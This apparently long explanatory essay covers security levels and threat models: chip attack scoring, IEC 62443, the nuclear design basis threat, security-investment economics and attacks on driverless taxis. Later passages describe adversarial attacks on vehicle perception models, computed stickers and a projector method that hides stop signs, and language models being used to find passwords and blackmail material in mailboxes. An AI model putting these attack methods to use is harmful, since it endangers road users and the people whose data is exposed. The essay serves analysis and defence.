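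Breier and Hou propose giving the maker no credit for a chip's resistance until there is evidence of it. The amount of evidence required depends on how much damage a successful attack would do and how far it would spread. If breaking into one car exposes a secret that the whole fleet shares, and the damage would be major or severe, the maker needs test results from hardware like that used in production. If each car has its own key, and the key does not unlock other protections, an evaluation summary is enough unless someone has already published an attack on that kind of chip.

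The taxi company could use this rule to save money by giving each car a different key. It cannot do the same with the perception model, because every car runs the same weights. If it considers the theft of those weights a major loss, it still needs the more expensive tests.

Breier and Hou also advise closing easy routes before testing difficult ones. They reviewed ten published attacks on car components and found that seven used a debug, programming, boot, diagnostic or update mechanism, while only four attacked a cryptographic computation. Reading the taxi's memory through an open debug port would score 13 even for a stranger on the street, compared with 18 for the glitch. Until the company locks the port, glitch protection doesn't help, because a thief can get the same key with less effort.

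A score becomes a requirement once the company sets a target, such as feasibility of "low or below". To meet that target against the thief on the street, the taxi's computer needs 20 points, two more than it has. A chip that only an expert could defeat would add three, which is enough. Against the buyer of a scrapped computer, it needs twelve more points, which probably means using a different chip or storing the key elsewhere.

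These scores are less useful against states. Most of the server's 30 points represent up to six months of an expert's time, which is enough to deter an amateur. But an operation at RAND's OC4, with 100 people and a year, could do that search many times over. Every attack that scores 25 points or more gets the same rating, so the method cannot distinguish an attack that would be hard for a gang from one that would be hard for a superpower. The five factors also don't measure whether anyone with such resources wants to stop the taxis.

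### Zones and levels in a factory

Under IEC 62443, the family of standards for industrial computers, different parts of a plant can have different levels of protection. After an initial risk assessment, engineers divide the plant into zones, which are groups of equipment with similar risks, and conduits, which are the communication links between zones. They then assess the risks to each zone and conduit in detail and choose a target level for it, from IEC SL1 to IEC SL4.

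The target can be a set of seven numbers, one for each group of requirements:

1. identifying users and devices;
2. controlling what they may do;
3. keeping the system free of unauthorised changes;
4. keeping data confidential;
5. restricting the flow of data;
6. responding to events in time;
7. keeping the system available.

The IEC gives (3, 3, 3, 1, 2, 1, 3) as an example, in which the fourth number, for confidentiality, is only 1.

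Each grade has a list of required controls. Wypior, in *IEC62443*, counts 23 more requirements at IEC SL2 than at IEC SL1. The last two rows of this selection show the steps for confidentiality from PLCnext's *Foundational Requirements (FR) and System Requirements (SR)*, documentation from a maker of industrial controllers.

| Control | IEC SL1 | IEC SL2 | IEC SL3 | IEC SL4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
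| Logins for people | Required, but a group may share one | One for each person | Adds a second factor, such as a code, from untrusted networks | Second factor on every network |
| Logins for devices and software | Not required | Required | One for each device or program | As IEC SL3 |
| Connections from untrusted networks | Monitoring and control | Adds refusal unless someone with the right role approves | As IEC SL2 | As IEC SL2 |
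| Permissions | Limits on what users may do | Adds permissions by role | Adds temporary override by a supervisor | Adds approval by two people for dangerous actions |
| Confidential data | Protection from unauthorised readers | Adds protection in storage and on untrusted networks | As IEC SL2 | Adds protection between zones |
| Equipment leaving service | Not required | Removal of confidential data | Adds clearing of shared memory | As IEC SL3 |

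Besides the target level, the standard uses a capability level, which is what a product or system can provide when engineers set it up properly, and an achieved level, which is what the finished installation provides. A controller may be capable of IEC SL3 logins, but if everyone on the night shift uses the same account, the plant achieves only IEC SL1 for logins.

A system can also reach a level that one of its components cannot meet by itself. Plants often keep equipment for decades, and an old controller may be unable to tell one user from another. The owner can put it behind a newer device that checks each person's login. The standard calls this a compensating countermeasure and counts it towards the achieved level. IEC's *Industrial communication networks* (2013), the part that contains the requirements, allows such substitutions but expects designers to document them.

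Safety limits how strict the controls can be. According to the IEC, security measures should not interrupt essential services or emergency procedures. An office computer can lock out someone who mistypes a password several times. In a control room, the same rule might prevent an operator from shutting down an overheating reactor vessel, so the operator's workstation needs an exception, with a good lock on the control room door to keep unauthorized people out instead.

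The IEC standard specifies what a control must do and lets suppliers decide how, which encourages competition. But having every required control is weaker evidence of security than withstanding an attack. Common Criteria testers try to break the product and score what they find. An engineer who checks a plant against the IEC SL4 list learns that the controls are present, but not whether they would stop a highly motivated attacker with extended resources. A second factor on every login, for example, protects well against stolen passwords but does little about a component that a state altered before delivery.

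### The attacker a nuclear plant must defeat

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) describes the adversary and leaves each plant's operator to design the defence. This description, the design basis threat, has been part of the NRC's rules since 1979. Operators must defend against that adversary with "high assurance".

eCFR's *Purpose and scope*, the government's online text of the rule as of July 2026, describes well-trained attackers who are willing to kill or die. They know which equipment to reach, and carry automatic weapons and explosives. They may come as one group through one entrance or as several groups through different ones. Someone inside may give them information, open a door, disable the alarms or join the fighting. The operator must also prepare for vehicle bombs on land and water, for an insider acting alone, and for a cyber attack.

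A designer can test a security plan against these details. Extra guards at the main gate are not enough if a second group can enter elsewhere, nor is an alarm that one employee can switch off. The NRC's *Design Basis Threat* (2007) explains that operators use the threat to develop strategies for their own sites. NRC staff follow terrorist tactics and review the threat environment every year so the Commission can change the description when attackers change.

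The description also limits what an operator has to do. The operator is responsible for attackers up to the stated strength, and the state is responsible for anything stronger. A separate federal rule, 10 CFR 50.13, explicitly excuses operators from designing against attacks by an enemy of the United States, including a foreign government.

Drawing the limit is partly a political decision. When the NRC updated its rule on sabotage, it added attacks over the internet but left out attacks from the air, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC updates terrorism regulations*. The same report says designers and operators were confident that the thick concrete around a reactor would withstand very great impacts. That may be correct, but it is a claim about the building, and a description of the adversary would normally include any attack a terrorist could carry out. The operator would then show that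 the concrete was sufficient.

The limit is much harder to apply to computers. Operators must protect their systems against cyber attacks "up to and including the design basis threat", according to the NRC's *Cyber Security Event Notifications* (2015). But the public rule lists only "a cyber attack", without the detail it gives about weapons and vehicles, so an outsider cannot tell whether the assumed attacker resembles a lone criminal or an intelligence service.

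Handing over responsibility is also difficult in practice. Soldiers can recognise an armed force and meet it outside the fence, but an intrusion by a foreign service may look like ordinary crime for months. It also takes place inside the company's network, where the government usually has no access. Most companies have no written limit on their responsibility. If an intelligence service used the taxi company's server to block a city, nobody would have decided beforehand whether the company should have been able to prevent it.

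### Starting from the damage

Some engineers would base the level of protection on the damage a failure would do, regardless of who the attacker might be. River Caudle argued for this in a 2025 criticism of IEC 62443. PERA's complaint that companies can't easily compare attacker-based levels with their other risks supports the same conclusion. An engineer can calculate what happens when the pressure in a boiler doubles, but whether a foreign service is interested in that boiler is mostly guesswork, and the answer may change without anyone at the plant knowing.

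Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research centre, has developed a procedure called consequence-driven, cyber-informed engineering, which assumes that a skilled and determined attacker will get into the network. An organisation using the procedure first identifies the few events that would damage it most. Its analysts then trace the equipment, people and suppliers each event depends on, and work out how an attacker could cause it. Finally, its engineers change the design to block the attack or reduce the harm.

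This way of thinking can lead to protections that have nothing to do with computers. Waterfall Security Solutions' *2024 Cyber Attacks on OT Systems + Defensive Developments* (2025), slides from an industrial security vendor, uses the example of a boiler that might explode during a cyber attack. Someone whose life depended on it would probably prefer a spring-loaded valve to a longer password on the controller. The valve opens at a fixed pressure, whether the dangerous command came from a vandal or a state. The vendor complains that IEC 62443 has no obvious place for such a valve.

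ISA, which helps write IEC 62443, describes the standard as already consequence-based. In ISA's simplified formula, risk is consequence multiplied by likelihood, and likelihood depends partly on whether someone has the skill, resources and motivation to attack. Two identical boilers can therefore have different risks if one heats a school and the other a weapons laboratory that a foreign state wants to close. Caudle's rule would give both boilers the same level if their explosions would do the same damage.

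The stronger reply is that a company can judge from the consequences what to protect, but not which attacks to withstand. The taxi company doesn't need to know its enemies to see that a fleet-wide stop would be far worse than a smashed sensor, so it should spend more on the server than on the sensor. But it can't tell from this whether to worry most about old accounts, altered software from a supplier or an employee who takes bribes. These call for different protections, and a company that refuses to assume anything about the attacker has to prepare for all of them.

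This objection applies less to the valve than to most protections, because the valve limits damage instead of keeping people out. Someone on another continent cannot reach a mechanical valve through the network, but a maintenance worker with a grudge can still jam it with a wrench. Many kinds of damage cannot be limited this way. For example, once a thief has copied the perception model's weights, the company cannot get the copy back.

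Idaho's own procedure considers the attacker later, when analysts work out how someone could cause the chosen event, so the practical disagreement is mainly about whether to start with the damage or the attacker. Starting with damage makes sense because it is easier to estimate and rules out a lot of equipment that doesn't need expensive protection. But the choice of controls still depends on the adversary. If the taxi company requires two people to approve any order to stop the whole fleet, it can defeat a criminal who has stolen one password or a spy who has recruited one employee. The rule does nothing against a state that has altered the server's software to skip the approval step.

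## How much protection to buy, and against whom

Once engineers know which protections would stop an attacker, someone has to decide how many to pay for. Each further layer usually prevents less harm than the one before, so at some point the money would do more good elsewhere. That point is fairly easy to calculate when attacks arrive at a steady rate, like burglaries in a large city, but much harder when the attacker can study the defence and choose where to strike.

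### The Gordon–Loeb rule

Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, worked out how much a company should spend on protecting a set of information, such as a customer list. Let λ be the loss from a breach, t the chance that somebody attacks, and v the chance that an attack succeeds against the protection already in place. Gordon and Loeb write L for tλ, so a company that spends nothing more expects to lose vL. If it spends z, the chance of success falls from v to a smaller number, S(z, v), and the net benefit is

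[v − S(z, v)]L − z.

The company should keep spending until one more dollar reduces the expected loss by exactly one dollar. To find that point it needs a formula for S. One that Gordon and Loeb studied is

S(z, v) = v/(αz + 1),

where α measures how much protection a dollar buys.

Suppose that a breach would cost $10 million, an attack is certain, and v is 40%. The expected loss is then $4 million. If α is 0.00001 per dollar, the first $100,000 spent on security halves the chance of a breach, and each further $100,000 reduces it by less.

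| Total spending | Chance of breach | Expected loss | Saved by the last $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 40% | $4,000,000 | – |
| $100,000 | 20% | $2,000,000 | $2,000,000 |
| $200,000 | 13.3% | $1,333,000 | $667,000 |
| $300,000 | 10% | $1,000,000 | $333,000 |
| $400,000 | 8% | $800,000 | $200,000 |
| $500,000 | 6.7% | $667,000 | $133,000 |
| $600,000 | 5.7% | $571,000 | $95,000 |

The sixth $100,000 saves less than it costs, so the best total lies between $500,000 and $600,000. The exact figure comes from setting the saving from one more dollar equal to one dollar:

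αvL/(αz + 1)² = 1, so z = (√(αvL) − 1)/α.

Here αvL is 40, its square root is about 6.32, and the best spend is about $532,000. That leaves a 6.3% chance of a breach, which the company should accept because reducing it further would cost more than it would save.

Gordon and Loeb proved that, for two broad families of formulas, the best amount to spend never exceeds 1/e of the expected loss, or about 37%. In this example the ceiling is $1.47 million, nearly three times the best amount. According to *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016), Lelarge and Baryshnikov later extended the result to many other formulas, while Willemson and Hausken found cases in which it fails. The proof also assumes that every extra dollar buys a little more protection. Protection against spies often requires a large outlay before it works at all, as with a shielded room that is useless until it is finished. If that outlay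 is large enough, the best amount to spend can exceed the ceiling.

The exact amount to spend depends heavily on α, which companies have no established way to measure. If each dollar in the example bought a tenth as much protection, the best spend would rise to $1 million. If it bought a hundredth as much, the best spend would be zero, because even the first dollar would save only 40 cents. The most vulnerable system shouldn't always get the most money. *Investing in Cybersecurity* gives the example of a household appliance maker with several databases, where a breach of any one would cost $100 million. A database with a 60% chance of a breach gets $4 million. One with an 80% chance gets only $3 million, because in this example each million buys more protection for the weaker database, so the company can stop sooner.

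The calculation counts only the company's own losses. If attackers stopped every vehicle of the driverless-taxi company, they would also block ambulances and other people's cars. If the company lost $10 million and everyone else lost $30 million, the best spend for society, with the same v and α, would be about $1.16 million, more than twice what the company would choose. Gordon and Loeb also exclude catastrophic losses and the protection of national assets, where it makes little sense to treat a small chance of disaster as equal to its average cost.

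### When the attacker reacts

Gordon and Loeb treat t, the chance of an attack, as fixed. This is reasonable for accidents, since protecting one mast from lightning doesn't make a strike on the next mast more likely. It is also reasonable for casual attackers, who try whatever system they come across. Although any single prankster is unpredictable, thousands of them produce a fairly steady number of incidents.

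*A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (Callegaro, Fontana and colleagues, 2025) makes the timing of attacks more realistic by letting them come in bursts, as they often do after someone discovers a new flaw. In one simulation, each attack directly sets off 0.6 further attacks on average. Under this model, a company does better by raising its spending during a burst than by following a fixed plan. But the bursts arrive at the same rate however well the company protects itself, so these attackers don't respond to the defence either.

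An attacker who looks for the weakest point does respond. Several methods for deciding which American infrastructure to protect from terrorists use the formula

risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence,

which is the same product as Gordon and Loeb's expected loss. Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, objected that the three numbers are subjective and that the resulting scores don't show how best to divide a budget. The formula also ignores correlations between the three. Suppose, for example, that a server is open to attack on one day in ten, during maintenance, and that someone attacks it on one day in ten. Multiplying the two gives a break-in on one day in a hundred. But if the attacker can see when maintenance takes place, every attack succeeds, and there are ten times as many break-ins as the formula predicts.

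Cox's more basic objection is to guessing the probability of an intelligent opponent's decision. The defender can instead predict the attacker's best response to each defence the budget allows, then pick the defence whose predicted response does the least harm.

That prediction depends on what the attacker knows. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, describe an attacker who has seen the defender's ranking of five possible attacks. The attacker avoids the two that the defender thinks most likely, because guards may be waiting, and the two least likely, because they may not work. The attacker is then certain to choose the third, so the ranking becomes wrong once the attacker has seen it.

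Secrecy doesn't solve the problem. In another example, terrorists can attack one of two ports. An attack has a 30% chance of success at port A and a 60% chance at port B, and a successful attack on either would kill a million people. The defender can protect one port heavily, which cuts the deaths there to 100,000, or both lightly, which cuts the deaths at either to 200,000.

If the terrorists know only these odds, they will choose port B. Protecting it heavily saves 540,000 lives on average, compared with 480,000 for protecting both ports lightly. But if they can find out beforehand whether the attack on port B would work, they will learn 40% of the time that it would fail, and attack port A instead. Heavy protection at port B still saves 540,000 lives, but light protection at both now saves 576,000. The best defence therefore depends on what the terrorists can learn, even when the defender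 knows the same odds.

Brown and Cox add that better information can make attackers less dangerous, because they may discover that neither attack would work and give up. Terrorists who can test both plans give up 28% of the time. They attack the other 72% of the time and always succeed, while those who can test nothing succeed 60% of the time, so testing would lead to fewer attacks but more deaths.

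### One guard and two rooms

A small game illustrates the difference between attackers. A company has one guard and two rooms, a vault with goods worth 8 and a storeroom with goods worth 2. The guard stops any intruder who enters the guarded room, but an intruder who enters the other room takes everything in it.

Suppose the intruder picks a room by tossing a coin. If the guard always stays in the vault, the intruder gets nothing half the time and 2 the other half, so the average loss is 1. Moving the guard to the storeroom on some nights would raise the average loss, because it would expose the more valuable room.

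An intruder who knows the company's plan will always rob the storeroom, and the company will lose 2 every time. It can do better by making the guard's position unpredictable. Let p be the share of nights that the guard spends in the vault. The intruder can expect to gain 8(1 − p) by trying the vault and 2p by trying the storeroom, and will choose whichever is larger. The company should therefore make the two equal:

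8(1 − p) = 2p, so p = 0.8.

The guard should spend 80% of nights in the vault and 20% in the storeroom, in random order. The average loss is then 1.6, whichever room the intruder tries.

| Guard's plan | Intruder picks at random | Intruder knows the plan | Intruder knows where the guard is tonight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always in the vault | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 80% vault, 20% storeroom | 1.6 | 1.6 | 3.2 |

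The last column describes an insider who can read each night's roster. Random movement weakens security against this person, who waits for a night when the vault is empty.

A company that isn't sure about its intruder can choose a plan by estimating the probability q that the intruder knows which plan it uses. If an intruder who doesn't know picks at random, always guarding the vault loses 1 + q on average. The random plan loses 1.6, so it is worth using only if q is above 60%. A company that mostly faces careless intruders should therefore always guard the vault.

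Most computer protections are fixed in place, but a security team can change what it inspects. If the taxi company's team always inspects the command server and never the computers at the repair depot, an attacker who learns this will start at the depot. A few surprise inspections there would make the depot a less attractive target.

The game also assumes that an intruder is certain to come, and most computers never face anyone so determined.

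### Weak targets that nobody attacks

Herley argues that cybercriminals who attack at scale have to make a profit on average. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) illustrates this with a password based on a dog's name. Knowing the name may occasionally get an attacker into a bank account, but hardly anyone exploits this weakness, because finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the information is worth.

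Attackers who get into a computer also have trouble making money from it. Banks can reverse most fraudulent transfers once they discover them, so thieves need accomplices to turn the money into irreversible payments. Herley cites figures from the early 2010s showing that criminals could sell access to infected computers for only $100 to $180 per thousand. The owners of a network of hijacked computers that sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 apparently earned just $2.7 million from it.

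Herley uses this reasoning to decide which attacks people can ignore. The safest to ignore are those that take effort for each victim and have few profitable victims, who are hard to recognise. Reading a stranger's screen from nearby is one example. If one screen in 100,000 is worth the trouble, and the criminal needs one attempt in 20 to succeed, he must find a visible sign that is 5,000 times as common among profitable victims as among everyone else. Most people can therefore do without a privacy filter. A lawyer working on a large merger may need one, since a spy who wants that lawyer's files already knows whom to watch.

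Herley suggests that banks make the criminal's choice of targets even harder by creating phantom accounts that look worth attacking but contain no money. Suppose a criminal has found a group of customers in which one account in 15 is profitable, and needs one in 20 to break even. If the bank adds one phantom account for every real one, only one in 30 is profitable and the criminal loses money, even though the bank hasn't strengthened any passwords.

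All of this depends on it being expensive to give each victim personal attention, and language models have made that much cheaper. In *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) tested models on half a million e-mails from 150 employees of Enron, the failed energy company. A model found more than 600 passwords, about twice as many as a conventional search tool. Without human help, a model also found evidence of an affair, which a blackmailer could have used. Searching all the mail for passwords and similar secrets cost between $60 and $100, or less than a dollar per employee.

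*Ransomware 3.0* (2025) puts the cost of a complete run of an automated ransomware prototype at about $0.70, and predicts that criminals will find it worthwhile to attack smaller victims. In Herley's example, one person in 10,000 is a profitable victim and the attacker needs one success in 20 attempts to break even, which would fit a criminal who spends $50 per attempt and collects $1,000 per success. At $0.70 per attempt, one success in about 1,400 is enough, so the visible sign used to choose targets needs to be only seven times as common among profitable victims as in the whole population, instead of 500 times. The true cost is higher, because $0.70 doesn't cover collecting the money. Even so, people who were once safe because attacking them wasn't worth a criminal's time now have less reason to rely on that.

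### Precautions that nobody can prove unnecessary

A company that wants to save money by dropping precautions will have trouble finding evidence against any of them. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, points out that a break-in can show that a system was insecure, but years without one can't show that it is secure, because the attack may not have come yet. No observation can therefore prove a precaution unnecessary. Herley used a password of six lowercase characters at a major online retailer for fifteen years without trouble, and even that doesn't refute the claim that such passwords are unsafe.

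Comparing people who take a precaution with people who don't may not show whether it helps either. Passengers on ships with and without lifeboats fare the same until a ship sinks. If an attack harms one user in a million each year, researchers would probably have to follow millions of users for several years to see whether a precaution helps.

As a result, security rules tend to accumulate. Any new attack, real or imagined, can justify adding a rule, but nothing that happens later justifies removing it. One such rule is to use a different password for every account. A person with 100 accounts and reasonably strong passwords would have to remember as much random information as the first 1,362 decimal places of π contain.

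Herley's remedy is to state the conditions under which a precaution should make a visible difference. No outcome can disprove an engineer's warning that a sufficiently motivated attacker could use a taxi's debug port. The company could instead predict that, among taxis parked on the street overnight, those with locked ports will have fewer intrusions next year than those without. If a large enough trial finds no difference, the company can spend the money on something else.

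Such trials work for protection against vandals and thieves, who cause plenty of incidents to count. A state may attack once in ten years or never, so buyers have to rely mainly on judgement and can easily buy too much or too little protection against one. Herley observes that waste matters less when most of the effort is spent once, as when engineers formally analyse a piece of software, than when it recurs, as when employees lose time to password rules every week. A company therefore has more reason to accept a precaution it can't test if most of the effort is spent once.

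### Hardening a small force

Armed forces can't assume that attackers will ignore them, and they have too many computers to protect all of them against the best attackers. The Defense Science Board concluded in 2013 that protecting every American military system to that level was neither feasible nor affordable. It proposed different responses to different parts of its six-tier scale of attackers.

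Ordinary defences, done properly, can stop attackers in Tiers I and II, who use known flaws. The Pentagon was far from managing even this. Its own test teams, using tools downloaded from the internet, disrupted military exercises so badly that organisers typically had to restart them without the intrusion. Fixing known flaws isn't enough against attackers in Tiers III and IV, who find new ones, so the armed forces also need ways to limit the damage when someone gets in.

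The Board relied on deterrence for Tiers V and VI. The few states at that level have a lot to lose if the United States retaliates. But deterrence works only if American forces can still strike back after an attack on their computers. The Board therefore recommended hardening a small part of the armed forces and keeping it separate from the rest. Its notional example was 20 aircraft, chosen by tail number, out of a fleet of hundreds. These aircraft would have no other missions, because working alongside the rest of the fleet could expose them to the same attacks. Together with other protected weapons, such as submarines carrying long-range cruise missiles, they would give a president an alternative to nuclear retaliation.

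The Defense Science Board's *Task Force on Cyber Deterrence* (2017) called such a force a "Thin Line", and expected the most capable attackers to stay well ahead of American infrastructure's defences for at least another decade. It was less willing to accept vulnerability to Iran and North Korea, and wanted the government and private companies to strengthen their defences against both. It also described the limits of deterrence. A country can retaliate only if it knows who attacked, whereas better defences discourage any attacker. Some terrorists won't be put off by any punishment, and a state already fighting a major war with the United States would have little reason not to attack American military computers.

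A company can copy much of this strategy. The taxi company can fix known flaws everywhere, practise restarting its service after a break-in, and put the command that stops the whole fleet on a small, separate computer that does nothing else. It can't threaten a foreign state, so it has to leave retaliation to its government. Separation works only when a small part is worth protecting by itself. Twenty hardened aircraft are useful even if an attacker disables the rest, but hardening twenty taxis wouldn't keep the perception model secret, because a thief could copy the weights from any other car.

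## Casual tampering and engineered attacks on driverless vehicles

Driverless taxis have carried passengers in American cities for several years, so their operators know a good deal about who attacks them. Most attackers needed no technical skill. Researchers have developed much cleverer attacks, in which a computed pattern of stickers or light makes a car's perception model misread a stop sign. An operator with a limited budget has to decide how much to spend on defending against each kind.

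### Cones, eggs and fifty taxis in one street

In the summer of 2023, an anonymous group called Safe Street Rebel began disabling driverless cars in San Francisco with traffic cones to protest against companies testing them there. KQED's *SF Activists Protest, Immobilize Driverless Cars With Traffic Cones* describes two masked members who ran into the street, put a cone on the bonnet of an empty car and left on e-bikes. The car flashed its lights and stayed where it was, as cars in this state usually do until someone removes the cone. The group did this dozens of times in a few months. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, had about 100 cars on the streets at a time, and its rival Cruise had up to 300.

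The trick works because the software is cautious by design. Ziwen Wan, who studied open-source driving software at the University of California, Irvine, said developers make it as conservative as possible because a safety violation would be very serious. Stopping is usually a sensible response to a fault or an unfamiliar object, but it also means that anyone can stop the car just by confusing it. Making the software less cautious around cones would be risky, because cones often mark road works. Westword, a Denver newspaper, reports that Waymo recalled around 3,800 vehicles in June 2026 after several drove into construction zones on freeways.

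Traffic cones can still stop a driverless car. Since Waymo opened in Denver in September 2026, a man has blocked its cars with his Toyota and traffic cones and thrown eggs at them about 30 times, according to Stumpf's *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months*. Waymo says it had to take the cars out of service and pay up to $2,000 for cleaning. The man's motive is unknown, but Police1's *Man has trapped Waymos in cones and egged them 30+ times* (2026) reports that his car is registered to a company that leases vehicles to a rival ride service. He has little skill and spends little money, but he is far more persistent than the typical prankster.

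The software engineer Riley Walz stopped a larger number of taxis without touching any of them. Hong (2026), in *A San Francisco ‘tech prankster’ got 50 Waymos ordered*, describes how 50 people ordered a Waymo to the same dead-end street at the same time. The cars piled up, and the company disabled rides until the next morning. Bedigan (2025), in *Road to nowhere*, dates the prank to July 2025 and says the shutdown covered only the immediate area. Computer engineers call this a denial-of-service attack, which overwhelms a service with requests. Passwords and encryption would not have prevented it, because each order came from a real customer using the app normally.

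A limit on how many cars the dispatch software sends to one street would have helped. It would also be useful without pranksters, since dozens of cars had already blocked a residential cul-de-sac by mistake in 2023, according to KQED.

### Attacks on cars with people inside

Arson is harder to design against. During protests against immigration raids in Los Angeles in June 2025, people set fire to five Waymos, according to CBS News' *Waymo suspends car service in downtown Los Angeles* (2025). 404 Media's *Waymo Pauses Service in Downtown LA Neighborhood* (2025) reports that the company responded by stopping its cars from driving into the downtown area. This protects cars and passengers, but it also lets a small crowd close part of a city to the service.

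Maxwell (2026) reports in *Passenger Films Waymo Driving Through Lit Firework, Another Empty Robotaxi Catches Fire* that an empty Waymo in San Francisco caught fire on 4 July 2026 after driving through a lit firework. Software that recognised fireworks and steered around them would prevent that kind of accidental fire, but would do little against an arsonist who walks up to a stationary car.

The most serious cases involve passengers. On 9 May 2026, two men stopped a Waymo in San Francisco with a passenger in the front seat. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1599*, the car stayed still after one man grabbed its bumper, and remote support refused the passenger's request to move it while the men smashed the windows. *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026) reports that this lasted about ten minutes and that the passenger couldn't sound the horn. In January,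 another man punched the windows of a Waymo for six minutes while shouting at the three people inside for "giving money to a robot". When they called for help, staff told them to stay in the car.

A human driver might have edged forward or reversed away. A driverless car that did the same would risk running over whoever was holding the bumper, and its software would have to distinguish an attacker from a drunk or a child. Staying still is safer for the people outside but can be more dangerous for the passengers. An emergency control inside the car could let them escape, but passengers have no such override, according to SFist's *What Happens When the Waymo You're Riding In Gets Attacked* (2026). If one were added, a passenger could use it as a joke or to steal the car.

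### Remote help and recorded evidence

Operators rely on remote staff to get cars out of trouble. Waymo's staff answer questions from the car, which keeps driving itself. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) reports that about 70 are on duty at a time for more than 3,000 vehicles, or roughly one for every 43. That may be enough when a few cars need advice about road works, but not when hundreds get stuck at once. Only a special team in the United States can move a stopped vehicle, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026).

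Remote help also depends on a connection. When a power cut put out San Francisco's traffic lights in December 2025, Waymos stopped in the streets and caused gridlock. Experts quoted in Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) suspected that the mobile network had failed too, which would have cut the cars off from their remote helpers. A mobile signal jammer could have the same effect on a few streets.

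Giving remote staff full control of a car would make rescues easier, but it would also give more power to anyone who took over a staff account. An intruder can do less harm if staff can only advise and the car rejects dangerous advice. Seven operators told the US Senate that their cars would reject it. Senator Markey's office replied that a federal investigation of an incident involving a Waymo cast doubt on this claim.

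Sometimes a person at the scene can move a driverless car out of the way fastest. After a mass shooting in Austin in March 2026, a Waymo blocked an ambulance. A police officer scanned a code on the side of the car to reach Waymo's specialists, got in and drove it into a garage. This took less than three minutes, but the ambulance had already left to look for another route. The system has to be usable by an officer under stress while keeping out anyone impersonating one.

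Camera footage is the main evidence of tampering, but it deters people only if somebody is willing and able to use it. Cameras recorded a man slashing the tyres of Waymos in San Francisco over three days in 2024, and OECD's *Waymo Slasher Charged with 17 Counts of Robotaxi Vandalism* (2024) lists the 17 charges that followed. In Denver, the police have photographs and video of the suspect in an egging, but prosecutors said they didn't believe he had committed a crime because the eggs did no damage. The investigation is continuing.

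The operator also controls the recordings. Barmann reports that the passenger in the May attack asked Waymo for its video and the company refused. The police, who had recorded the case as "malicious mischief", couldn't seek a warrant for the video unless Waymo wanted to press charges over its damaged car. Passengers who depend on the cameras for safety may therefore get little help from them after an attack.

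### Owners who fool their own cars

Many private cars can steer themselves but still require a driver to watch the road. Some owners defeat the system that checks whether they are watching. Early versions of Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, mainly checked for a slight pull on the steering wheel, which a small weight can produce. In 2018 the US road-safety regulator ordered a company to stop selling a $199 weight for this purpose. In 2021 testers at the magazine Consumer Reports hung a weighted chain on the wheel and got a Tesla to drive around a closed track with the driver's seat empty.

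These owners have unlimited access to the car and plenty of time, so locks and seals are of little use against them. They are also among the people most likely to die if the trick works. It is better to measure attention more directly, for example with a camera that follows the driver's eyes, since a chain can't imitate a driver's gaze. Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023 to strengthen their warnings and checks, after the regulator found that the existing ones might not prevent misuse.

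### The stop-sign debate

A computed attack on a stop sign is an adversarial example. The attacker uses a perception model to calculate a pattern, then prints it on stickers or a poster. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) describes the first successful attack of this kind on a commercial car's sign recognition in real driving conditions. Researchers continue to develop new versions, such as the edge patches in *The Outline of Deception* (Ji and Hu, 2025).

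In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) questioned why an attacker would compute a pattern to make a driverless car misread a stop sign. An attacker who wants cars to crash at a junction can put a bag over the sign, cover it with a picture of another sign or knock it over. None of this requires knowledge of machine learning. Knocking the sign over also makes the model miss it every time, in any light and from any angle, while a computed pattern may fail on a model that the attacker hasn't seen.

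A driverless car has to cope with missing stop signs even if nobody ever attacks it, because signs blow over in storms and some junctions that should have one don't. Gilmer and colleagues doubt that a model would be better if it resisted tiny malicious changes but recognised ordinary signs less well. Preparing for missing signs also provides some protection against computed stickers. If a car has a detailed map that includes the stop sign, it can slow down whether the sign is on the ground or covered in stickers. A map helps less against a false sign added by an attacker, because cities put up temporary signs all the time. But an attacker can also add a sign without any calculation, by buying a real stop sign.

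At the time, many researchers worked on changes too small for people to notice. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system where an attacker would need such a change, but found no convincing example. They accepted that a less noticeable attack may last longer or be easier to deny, but considered this useful to the attacker, not necessary.

Lovisotto, Turner and colleagues (2021), in *SLAP*, agree that sticking patches on a sign is equivalent to removing or covering it. They propose using a projector instead, which an attacker can switch on for one vehicle and off before the next. The attacker films the sign while projecting 27 plain colours onto it in turn, then trains a small neural network on the footage to predict how each colour will look to a camera. The attacker uses these predictions to compute a pattern that the projector can produce. In dim light, the projected patterns hid stop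 signs from the tested models in up to 99% of camera frames.

Daylight is a serious obstacle to projector attacks. According to the paper, an ordinary 2,000-lumen projector adds about 2,000 lux over a square metre, compared with around 18,000 lux from a sunny sky. Training the model on such attacks, known as adversarial training, stopped most of them but made the model less accurate on normal signs.

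| Attack on a stop sign | What the attacker needs | Which vehicles it affects | What people see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covering it or knocking it over | A bag or some strength | All that rely on seeing the sign, including those with human drivers | No stop sign |
| Computed stickers | Machine-learning skill, a similar model and access to the sign | Those whose model the pattern fools, until someone removes it | A stop sign with odd stickers |
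| Computed light | The same skill, a projector, a clear view of the sign and dim light | Those whose model the pattern fools while the projector is on | Coloured light for a few seconds |

The last column matters more than Gilmer and colleagues acknowledge. Human drivers will soon notice and report a missing sign, but they can still read a sign with stickers on it, so that sign may stay up for months.

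### Tests on commercial cars

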